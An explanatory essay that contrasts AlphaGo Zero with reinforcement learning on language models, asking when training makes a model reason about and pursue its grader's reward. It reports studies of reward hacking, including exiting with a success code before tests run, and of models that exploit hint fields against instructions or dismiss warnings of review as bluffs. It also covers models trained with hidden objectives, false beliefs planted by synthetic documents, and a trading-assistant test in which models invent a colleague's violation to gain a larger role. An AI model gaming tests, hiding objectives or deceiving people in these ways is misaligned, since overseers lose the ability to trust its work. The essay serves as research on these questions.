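GRPO would reinforce this. Suppose that the policy starts by choosing at random, so about half of each group passes and the advantages are +1 and −1. Catching errors gets +1 on half the tasks and −1 on the other half, so the updates towards catching errors in general cancel out. Answers that agree with the cue get +1 on 90% of tasks and −1 on 10%, an average of +0.8, so the updates towards following the cue add up if the network can detect it.

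The result depends on how much the graders disagree. Let m be the share of tasks that reward the more popular behaviour, and let c be the cue's accuracy, which is the same for every kind of grader. Always choosing the more popular behaviour earns m on average and following the cue earns c, so following the cue is better only if c is greater than m. If 95% of the graders reward catching errors, a policy that follows the 90%-accurate cue does worse than one that ignores it. In Go, m is 1, so even a perfect cue adds nothing.

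Real tasks are less stark than this. Nearly all coding graders reward code that works, and the differences between graders may decide the outcome on only a small share of tasks. If that share is 10%, the benefit of the cue falls from 0.4 to 0.04. Following a cue can also lower the reward, for instance if training penalises long reasoning. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a strategy that reinforcement learning always favours, but only if the model is capable enough, its reward function is easy enough to infer, and penalties for length are set aside.

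People who use chatbots may already have seen the case where m is close to 1. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026), suspects that many of the stock phrases in chatbot prose come from language-model judges that score style in much the same way on every task. A model trained with such a judge doesn't need to work out what each task rewards. He calls the result a "reward-instilled reflex" and contrasts it with "flexible reward-pursuit", which changes with the evidence. He says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can explain accurately why one of its verbal habits annoys a particular user and then keep doing it. We would expect this from a habit that training rewarded on every task, and it is poor evidence that the model is reasoning about its grader.

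A commenter on the essay adds that complex graders and realistic prompts make it harder to guess what will score well, which lowers c in the example. When a grader mixes many criteria, the easiest way to get a high score may be to do the work sensibly.

### Hidden and varying tasks in theory

Reinforcement-learning theory has a name for a family of related tasks. In a *contextual* Markov decision process, each episode has a context that stays the same throughout and determines the rewards and transitions. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) describes all language generation in this way, with the input text as the context. In that version the model can see the context. To describe a hidden grader, we can split the context into the prompt x, which the model sees, and the grader g, which it does not. The best answer y is then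 the one that maximises

Σ P(g|x) · r(x, y, g)

where the sum runs over all the graders that might lie behind the prompt. In the example with the cue, P(g|x) is 0.9 for one grader and 0.1 for the other, so the best policy writes for the first.

A policy may be unable to tell from the prompt which grader will be used, for two reasons. Sometimes the same prompt occurs with different graders, and no amount of training could remove the uncertainty. In other cases the prompt does determine the grader, but the policy has not seen enough tasks to infer which one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this second kind of uncertainty turns even a fully observed task into a partially observed one, which they call the *epistemic POMDP*.

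Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The map always shows where the otters are, so in principle nothing is hidden. In the zoos used for training, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map beats looking through windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, it should have looked through the windows instead.

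The formal model treats the new zoo as a random draw from all the zoos consistent with what the robot saw in training, and the robot cannot tell which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward on new tasks equals its expected reward in this model, as long as the assumed range of possible tasks is right. The best policy for new tasks may therefore gather information or hedge, even if neither was ever worthwhile in training.

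In another experiment, an agent had to guess what an image showed and lost a point for each wrong guess until it got one right. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to name the most likely label every time, so when its first guess about an unfamiliar image was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. An agent that crossed off each failed label and tried the next one did better on new images, although the two performed equally well in training.

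Language models may not learn to infer their graders, even though this is the best policy on unfamiliar tasks. Ghosh and colleagues' result is some evidence for this, since ordinary training failed to find the best policy for unfamiliar tasks. A language model trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 tasks could memorise what each one rewards. Without ever following a cue, it would earn 1.0 in training and, in the example above, 0.5 on new tasks.

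Inferring the grader brings more reward *during training* only when memorising fails. Memorising fails if the same prompt occurs with different graders, or if there are so many tasks that the policy seldom encounters one twice. Large language-model runs seem closer to the second case than to the zookeeper's few zoos. When a policy encounters most tasks for the first time, its reward depends on how well it handles new tasks throughout training. How close a run is to this case depends on how often it repeats tasks and how similar the tasks are.

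An agent with tools can also look for the grader instead of guessing what it rewards. Suppose the rewarded behaviour earns 1, and opening a test file raises the chance of choosing that behaviour from 0.5 to 0.9 but takes time that reduces the reward by 0.05. The expected reward is then 0.85 if the agent opens the file and 0.5 if it doesn't. A careful programmer would also open the file, to find out what the code is supposed to do.

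### When inference becomes reward-seeking

One objection to this whole argument is that working out what a task requires is ordinary competence. Prompts leave out a lot. Someone who asks for a program to read dates wants it to handle leap years, and a good programmer will assume so.

Nostalgebraist presses this point against the idea of "metagaming". Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. One example is a coding model that wonders whether hidden tests will check more than the visible ones do. Nostalgebraist asks what a scenario's story is supposed to be. He argues that a language model receives text, and that any capable model will consider who or what produced that text and why. In his view, if the model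 oversteps limits that the scenario's writer never stated, the writer is at fault. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves write that metagaming is not inherently harmful, and their definition excludes cases where the prompt gives all the available information about feedback.

The objection seems right about most of the inference that training rewards. The value of a cue, as calculated above, is the same whether a model uses it to learn what the user wants or what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their measurements. If a model comes to believe that its grader rewards a certain style of loop and starts to write loops in that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. They call the second possibility "belief transfer". To rule it out, they give the model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the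 user prefer.

The same move makes it possible to say when competence becomes reward-seeking. A belief about the grader can serve as evidence of what the user wants, in which case it should stop mattering once the user's wishes are clear. In a reward-seeker it continues to guide behaviour even then. Suppose that the user and the grader want the same thing on 90% of tasks and opposite things on the rest, and that a capable policy can work out both:

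| Policy | Reward where they agree (90%) | Reward where they differ (10%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit, right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does what the user wants | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does what the grader rewards | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

A model that only tries to understand the user can achieve most of the possible gain, from 0.5 to 0.9. Training favours attention to the grader only for the last 0.1, which comes from tasks where the grader rewards something the user does not want. Even this advantage can disappear if the grader is harder to read than the user. A policy that guesses the grader correctly 85% of the time earns less than one that does what the user wants. Varied and hidden graders therefore make inference valuable, but how much they favour reward-seeking over competence depends on how often the graders are wrong and how easily the model can tell.

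*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an experiment in which the instruction calls for one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint indicates that the scoring rewards the other kind. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than either an earlier version or the released o3, which had gone through safety training. The pattern held when the experimenters renamed the field that contained the hint. The late version still sometimes followed the hint after they told it, more and more emphatically, that they did not want it to.

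That last result is hard to explain as ordinary competence, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. In some runs, the model concluded that the developers really intended it to exploit the hint, or that a warning about human review was a bluff. If the model sincerely misread its instructions, it was mistaken about what people wanted. But these mistakes also led to the higher score, and it is hard to tell from a transcript whether the misreading came before the pursuit of the score or resulted from it.

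A conditional habit, like a memorised lookup table, can score well without representing a grader. A policy might learn to write code that stops on errors whenever a project has a certain kind of test file, and in training this can earn the same 0.9 as reasoning about the grader. But if the evidence takes an unfamiliar form, such as a sentence in the project's notes stating that the tests have changed, a policy with a general concept of a grader can respond to it, while a habit tied to the old file will not.

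## What each network knows about its own training

Whether a policy has a general concept of a grader depends largely on what it learned before reinforcement learning began. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and received only board positions as input. A language model is first pretrained on text that includes forum posts about failing unit tests, advice on what examiners look for, textbooks on reinforcement learning, and articles about AI systems that cheated in training.

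Some Go programs also had earlier training, so the important difference is what that training contained. DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players before having it play against itself. Game records contain little more than moves and results, so they can teach a network a great deal about how people play Go but nothing about how AI systems learn. A language model pretrained only on weather reports would also learn almost nothing about that.

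### Concepts inside chess networks

A network can form concepts that nobody taught it, so starting from random weights doesn't rule out forming a concept of the grader. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in a network that had never seen a human game. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a board position. "Has both bishops", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both and 0 otherwise.

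For each concept, the researchers ran the network on up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the concept. A penalty on the weights limited the probe to a small share of the activations, which made it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. They also trained probes on the raw board to see how much the network's computation had added.

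Probes found many chess concepts in the network. After 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained over 75% of the variation in position scores from the chess engine Stockfish. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. Early in training, the value estimate depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety became important only later.

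Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that such networks can look further ahead. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine built like AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has looked ahead, it should hold information about h4 when it makes that choice.

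They tested this with *activation patching*. They ran Leela on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, choosing an alteration that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

Across 22,500 puzzles, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced them by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that Leela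 can process positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play, though this varies a lot with the position.

None of this work found a concept of the grader, but nobody was looking for one, and these methods can't reliably show that a concept is absent. A probe can miss information that is spread over many activations or stored in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Lists of human concepts may also omit concepts that the network uses. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes concepts in AlphaZero that do not appear in human games.

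Looking only at a network's moves can also mislead us about what it computes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to test whether look-ahead breaks down on them or works normally and is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead, so a network can compute something useful that its final move doesn't reflect. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their results show that look-ahead exists but not how often it decides the move.

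A better reason to doubt that AlphaZero has a concept of its grader is that the same rules score every game in training. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the position, and this one would have the same value for every position, so a probe would have no variation to predict. The network could still contain some structure that we would call a concept of being scored, but training with a single grader gives it no use for one.

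### When competence requires a model

Some theoretical results show that an agent cannot be good at certain tasks without modelling its environment, so strong enough play might force a network to model its grader. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the best-known of these results. The agent in the paper receives a goal along with the current state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

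They show that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. As a simplified example, suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it. We offer the robot a choice of two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is 6, with a 65% chance of success, and "at most k" when k is 7, with a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7, even if nothing in the robot's design looks like a model of doors.

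If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the policy, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that always matches the best achievable chance of success (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent has only half that chance of success, the error is still at most 0.14 when n is 51. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails.

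An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to learn its environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal for every goal its next action can achieve, whatever those probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to AlphaGo Zero. It assumes an agent with many goals, but AlphaGo Zero has only one. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but the rules of Go forbid returning to an earlier position. The theorem's environment has no reward function, so we have to make the grader part of the state to ask whether a network models it. If the state consists of the board and the scoring rules in force, winning requires a model of the grader's output, which the value estimate provides. But the rules never change, so a network could play perfectly without representing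 that they could have been different.

Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test. He also extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and need to do well only on average. His proof treats prediction as betting. Suppose two situations look identical, but an outcome has a 90% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other, and earlier events reveal which is which. An agent that has forgotten those events wins half its bets, while one that remembers them wins 90%. If the two situations are equally common and an agent's average shortfall is 0.04, it can confuse them in at most a tenth of cases.

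Nayebi also shows that to do well across a mixture of tasks, an agent must track hidden conditions that change which decision is best. In his example, an animal should change both its foraging and its route home when a predator is nearby, even after the predator has gone out of sight. A hidden grader is plausibly such a condition, so a language model that scores close to the maximum on tasks with varied graders must retain, in some form, the cues that indicate which grader applies.

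This difference from Go is real, but it doesn't show that capable language models must be reward-seekers. The theorems assume an agent that already performs well and don't establish whether training will produce one. The retained cues may also support only a conditional habit, with no concept of a grader. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

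### Synthetic document finetuning

A language model learns the concept of a grader during pretraining, without needing pressure from reward. To test whether such knowledge affects behaviour, researchers have to change one part of it while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They often do this with *synthetic document finetuning*, which instils a belief by training a model on generated documents that treat it as true.

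Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model uses the description to list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then generates ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. Slocum and colleagues mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, as in pretraining. A short tag at the start of each synthetic document, along with the web pages, helps to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

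One of the researchers' false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and checked whether the answers fitted the higher temperature. Across 24 false claims, the model generally applied its new beliefs to tasks like these, and it kept most of them when a second model argued against them in a debate. When the researchers only stated a claim in the prompt, the model also used it in tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

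Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which finetuning teaches a model to treat facts listed in its prompt as true. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandons these beliefs when someone repeatedly challenges them.

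The same method can give a model opposite beliefs about its grader and its user, which contrastive belief tests require. AlphaGo Zero has no equivalent, because its input is a stack of board positions, which can't convey that its games will be scored differently.

### Documents about reward

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether training a model on documents about reward hacking changes how often it reward hacks. One set of documents described a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude tries to maximise reward and often reward hacks, while the other described Claude as following the user's intent and never reward hacking. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms, without demonstrations.

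In the largest model tested, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set also increased how often the model's private reasoning was about obtaining reward, from 0.5% to 7.3%. The second set increased this too, to 2.2%, apparently because some of its documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. So text that discourages reward hacking can still make a model think about reward more often, which matters if reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning is already there.

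These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed to tempt the model, and they told it that its reasoning was hidden from oversight. The effects mostly faded under more realistic training, and in several versions of that training the remaining increase in reasoning about reward was below 1%. But Hu and colleagues also took models that showed very little of this reasoning after instruction training and trained them with reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking. Afterward, the models that had earlier trained on the first set of documents sought reward substantially more than the others. This is some evidence that knowledge about reward can have little visible effect until reinforcement learning gives the model a use for it.

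Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model that deliberately exploits flaws in reward models. They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of answers. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents.

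After the document stage, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and scored each by how many relevant biases it exploited. They trained the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. They held out five biases by removing all training data in which any of them was relevant. They tested the model on five of the trained biases and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more.

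The result for the held-out biases matters most because DPO had never favoured an answer for exploiting them, so the model's information about them came from the documents. A lookup table or a habit tied to particular cues could not have taken the model from reading about these biases to exploiting them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited several biases and when it read documents about them, though in the original Llama the feature mostly responded to technical text, including chemistry.

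A model could also have passed this test by imitation. If the documents taught it that AI assistants tend to have all of these quirks, training it to show some may have brought out the rest without any reasoning about what a grader would reward. Before the researchers trained it to conceal its objective, the model explained its film recommendations by saying that reward models prefer them, but it could have learned that explanation from the documents too. The researchers also set out to produce this behaviour, so the experiment shows that knowledge about a grader *can* spread to new cases but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

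### Documents about reward hacks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) described several ways to cheat on coding tasks to a model, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. One method was to exit the program with a success code before any tests ran. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's own coding environments, where these methods worked. The model had started with only information about the methods, but it learned to use them and also began to misbehave on unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research.

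Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute replicated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these hacks in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models. On coding tasks whose prompts didn't describe the hacks, the original models never used them and the trained models used them very rarely.

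Reinforcement learning then made this small tendency common in the Olmo models. Both sizes reliably learned to hack in each of their two runs. Neither GPT-OSS model did, although both learned to hack when the prompt described the methods. Knowing about a hack was therefore not always enough for a model to learn to use it during training. The experiment also doesn't show that the documents were necessary, because the comparison runs used environments with the hacks disabled.

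Misalignment on other tasks was less consistent than in the original experiment. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. The smaller Olmo model invented a violation in 65% of cases after one run and 39% after the other, while the larger one did so in 25% and 15%. In the other tests, no run exceeded 15%.

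Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a stronger effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass mainly by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general. But when the prompt stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting, the model cheated just as much but otherwise remained about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, had also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit.

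If the prompt can change what a model learns from the same hack, then the effect of reinforcement learning depends partly on how the model interprets the hack. Pretraining presumably links cheating on tests with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat may also start to behave badly in other ways. An update that makes a Go network more likely to sacrifice a stone may affect how it plays elsewhere on the board, but the network has never learned to associate sacrifices with anything outside the game.

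Jose and Stastny also tried to remove the link beforehand, using 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning. It also learned to cheat sooner, within 10 to 15 training steps in nearly every run. But it became more misaligned than models without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When they used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack shifted towards that style of moral reasoning. Documents therefore seem better at adding associations than at overriding old ones, at least with this amount of training. This is also a reason for caution about the method, since a model can express a belief convincingly and still learn from later training as if it didn't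 hold it.

### Awareness of tests in Olmo 3

These experiments add knowledge on purpose, but researchers have also studied a model's ordinary training. The developers of Olmo 3 published checkpoints from every stage of its training, so researchers could trace how often its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. They sampled eight answers to each of 444 prompts from safety benchmarks, such as harmful requests and attempts to trick the model, and had another language model flag the mentions.

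At the last pretraining checkpoint sampled, about 1% of coherent reasoning texts contained such a mention. Supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, greatly raised the rate. DPO then reduced it sharply. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it again, by about half on average and by more on one benchmark with realistic prompts.

The finetuning data may explain the first rise. They came from another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned a test in 21% of its answers to a sample of safety prompts. The drop under DPO is harder to explain. Preferred answers mentioned tests 8% of the time and rejected ones only 1.6%. The researchers suggested that the model had moved towards the preferred answers' rate, which was lower than that of the finetuning data. Commenters objected that DPO strengthens whatever is more common in the preferred answers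 than in the rejected ones, however rare it is overall, so this difference should have raised the rate. Some other property of the preferred answers may have caused the drop.

The commenters also questioned the early jump in mentions of tests. The released base model, where finetuning began, mentioned tests in about 15% of cases, far more than the last pretraining checkpoint in the sample. One commenter suspected that the researchers had switched flagging models between stages. The researchers replied that they had used the same one for all the published results, and that the note suggesting otherwise came from an old draft. Another commenter tested the checkpoints in between and found that most of the jump came from a stage of training on a mix of long texts. If that is right, learning to predict text alone made these mentions much more common, before the model had trained on any example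 answers or received any reward.

A model can mention a test without reasoning about a grader, and some of the flagged passages only considered whether a user was joking or trying to provoke the model. But on questions where some answers mentioned a test and others did not, the model refused somewhat more often when it mentioned one. This gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, though unevenly. The pattern is compatible with Vigji's finding that Olmo 3 did not become more sensitive to beliefs about its grader, because a model can become more cautious when it suspects a test without working out what the test rewards.

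## How new behaviour is produced: tree search and sampled text

Olmo 3 already mentioned tests in some of its answers before reinforcement learning began, so the training could strengthen that behaviour. AlphaGo Zero also has to try a good move before it can learn to play it, but its tree search can't produce a thought about the grader.

### Noise and search in Go

An untrained network rates all moves about equally, so AlphaGo Zero's first games are close to random. Each game still has a winner, so the network can learn from it. As the network improves, it puts most of its probability on a few moves, and the search might then never try a good move that the network gives almost none.

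To prevent this, Silver and colleagues add randomness. Drawing the first 30 moves of each training game from the search probabilities leads to a wider variety of positions. The program also adds noise at the root of each search, which is the position currently on the board, by replacing the network's probability p for each move with

P = 0.75·p + 0.25·η

where the random numbers η add up to 1 across all the moves. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the total on a dozen or so moves and leaves the others with almost nothing.

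Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the noise gives it 0.2, so its P is about 0.05. In the search formula, with k = 1, the bonus for an untried move is P times the square root of the number of simulations so far. After 100 simulations the bonus is 0.5 with the noise and 0.001 without it, so with the noise the search will probably try the move. If the resulting position looks bad, the search rarely tries the move again. If it looks good, the move's visit count rises, and the network learns to give the move a higher probability in similar positions.

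The search also does not need noise to find good moves, and the network learns to copy the search's choices. AlphaGo Zero can therefore learn from a move it examined but did not play, whereas GRPO learns only from answers the model wrote.

Over many rounds of this process, the program went from random play to the corner sequences that human professionals use, and then to variations nobody had known. It sometimes learned things in an odd order. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

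All of these discoveries are moves, because the search tree has branches only for legal moves. Unlike all earlier Go programs, AlphaGo Zero can search moves that fill in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. But a thought about how the game will be scored is not a move, so its starting probability is exactly zero, and more noise or a longer search would not produce one.

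### A sentence that becomes part of the state

A language model writes by *autoregressive sampling*, drawing one token at a time from probabilities that depend on the text so far. At each step, the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* chooses from a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

Most of the exploration comes from this random draw, and a temperature setting controls how random it is. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities as they are. At 0.6, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.91 and 0.09, so the model takes the less likely option about half as often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 1 to train models and 0.6 to test them.

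Reasoning models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and each sentence in it becomes part of the input to every later step. Suppose a model is writing a sorting function and happens to sample the sentence "The hidden tests probably include an empty list." With the same weights, it might handle empty lists in 20% of its answers without that sentence and in 90% with it.

Because the text it samples becomes part of its input, a language model can try out whole approaches. Random changes to individual tokens would mostly produce garbled text, while a single sampled sentence can steer thousands of later tokens in a consistent direction. A move in Go also becomes part of the next state, but a stone records only that someone played there, so AlphaGo Zero cannot use its moves to record anything about the scoring for later use.

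The written thought may not always cause the change in behaviour. A model could remark on the hidden tests and then write the code it would have written anyway. It could also take the tests into account without mentioning them, in which case counting mentions in transcripts would underestimate the starting probability.

### How rare a behaviour can be

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. If that rate stayed constant, a million rollouts would contain about 100 examples. Beam's developers generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, enough for about 10,000 examples. Even a behaviour with a starting probability of 1 in 100 million would have about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a run of that size.

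Not every example would affect training, since GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all pass or all fail. A network that chose tokens uniformly at random, however, would almost never produce an example in the first place. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would write a given ten-token sentence with probability

(1/50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷.

Even if each of 100 million rollouts had 10,000 places where the sentence could start, the expected number of appearances would be about 10⁻³⁵. Counting a trillion different sentences that express the same thought would raise the expected number only to 10⁻²³. If one did appear, it would not affect the random tokens that followed.

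A probability of 1 in 10,000 is unremarkable for a sentence sampled from a pretrained model. A ten-token sentence has that probability if each token has a probability of about 0.4 given the text before it. Pretraining therefore gives the model the concept of a grader and makes sentences about graders common enough to appear in the text it samples during reinforcement learning.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

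Some training runs include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes it possible to calculate how far a rare behaviour could spread. Let π₀ be the starting policy and π the trained one. Training then maximises the average of

r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

over the answers y that the trained policy writes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, whose average is known as the KL divergence.

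At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The gain from giving slightly more probability to y is r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal for two answers a and b and rearranging gives

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

The best policy is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Training multiplies the starting odds of one output over another by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward and on β. The same formula applies to two groups of rollouts, such as reward-seeking ones and others, if all rollouts within a group get the same reward.

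With β = 0.1 and starting odds of 1 to 10,000, the results are as follows:

| Extra reward for reward-seeking | Odds multiplied by | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 to 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1 to 67 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2 to 1 |

A behaviour that earns no extra reward stays equally rare. One that turns failure into success on every task ends up in about 69% of rollouts. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no behaviour can do better than the one in the last row, so a behaviour with a starting probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ would remain negligibly rare, and one that starts at zero stays there however large the reward.

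How much protection this gives depends on β. The extra reward needed to reach even odds is β times the natural logarithm of the starting odds against the behaviour. For odds of 10,000 to 1, this is 0.92 when β is 0.1 and 0.009 when β is 0.001.

The smaller value is closer to some actual practice. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main comparison of algorithms and tested it separately at 0.001. The penalised model solved about as many problems on its first attempt as the unpenalised one, but far fewer within 128 attempts, although one might expect a penalty for moving away from the starting model to preserve its variety.

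Training may also stay close to the starting model without a penalty. *RL's Razor* finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples causes less forgetting of earlier abilities than supervised finetuning, even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. It attributes this to a bias towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. Among policies that always pass a test, the one closest to the starting model keeps the original odds between different ways of passing. But training need not reach that policy, and some simple models of training predict that the odds will change even when every way of passing earns the same reward.

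### Equal rewards and unequal starts

Geodesic Research, a group that studies how to give models good starting points for reinforcement learning, has published one such model. It has three possible actions and a separate adjustable score for each, and the probabilities depend on the scores. At each step, the score of an action changes in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward).

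Suppose actions A and B both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, while C earns 0. The average reward is 0.15, so A and B are both 0.85 better than average. The push on A is 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the push on B is half as large. A starts out twice as likely as B, and the larger push increases that ratio even though both actions earn the same reward. Geodesic calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

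Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training adjust only the weight on each policy. The weights of policies that earn less than the best available reward shrink toward zero. Among the policies that earn the best reward, the ratio of a more common policy's weight to a rarer one's keeps growing.

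On this account, a reward-seeking habit that starts out rare and earns nothing extra becomes even rarer relative to an equally successful habit that started out common. Under the penalised formula, the odds between them would stay the same. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) helps to explain the difference. It derives an equation in which an update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its current probability times a growth factor. If two answers had the same growth factor, the odds between them would not change. But the factor also depends on how common related answers are and how strongly training on one affects another, so a strategy with many common, similar answers can grow faster than an equally rewarded rare one.

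The starting point can matter for a while even when the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average and a hack earns 1. Suppose the model initially makes honest attempts in 10% of rollouts, hacks in 1% and fails in the rest. The average reward is 0.09, so the push on honest attempts is 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071 and the push on hacks is 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009. The model first learns to do the task honestly. But once it makes honest attempts 95% of the time, hacks 4% and fails 1%, the average reward is 0.80. Honest attempts then earn no more than the average and receive no push, while hacks still do, so with enough training this model always ends up hacking.

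Real training estimates these pushes from a limited number of samples. When Geodesic simulated this, runs with the same starting point sometimes ended differently because some happened to sample the hack early. A low starting probability therefore made hacking less likely within a given amount of training but did not rule it out.

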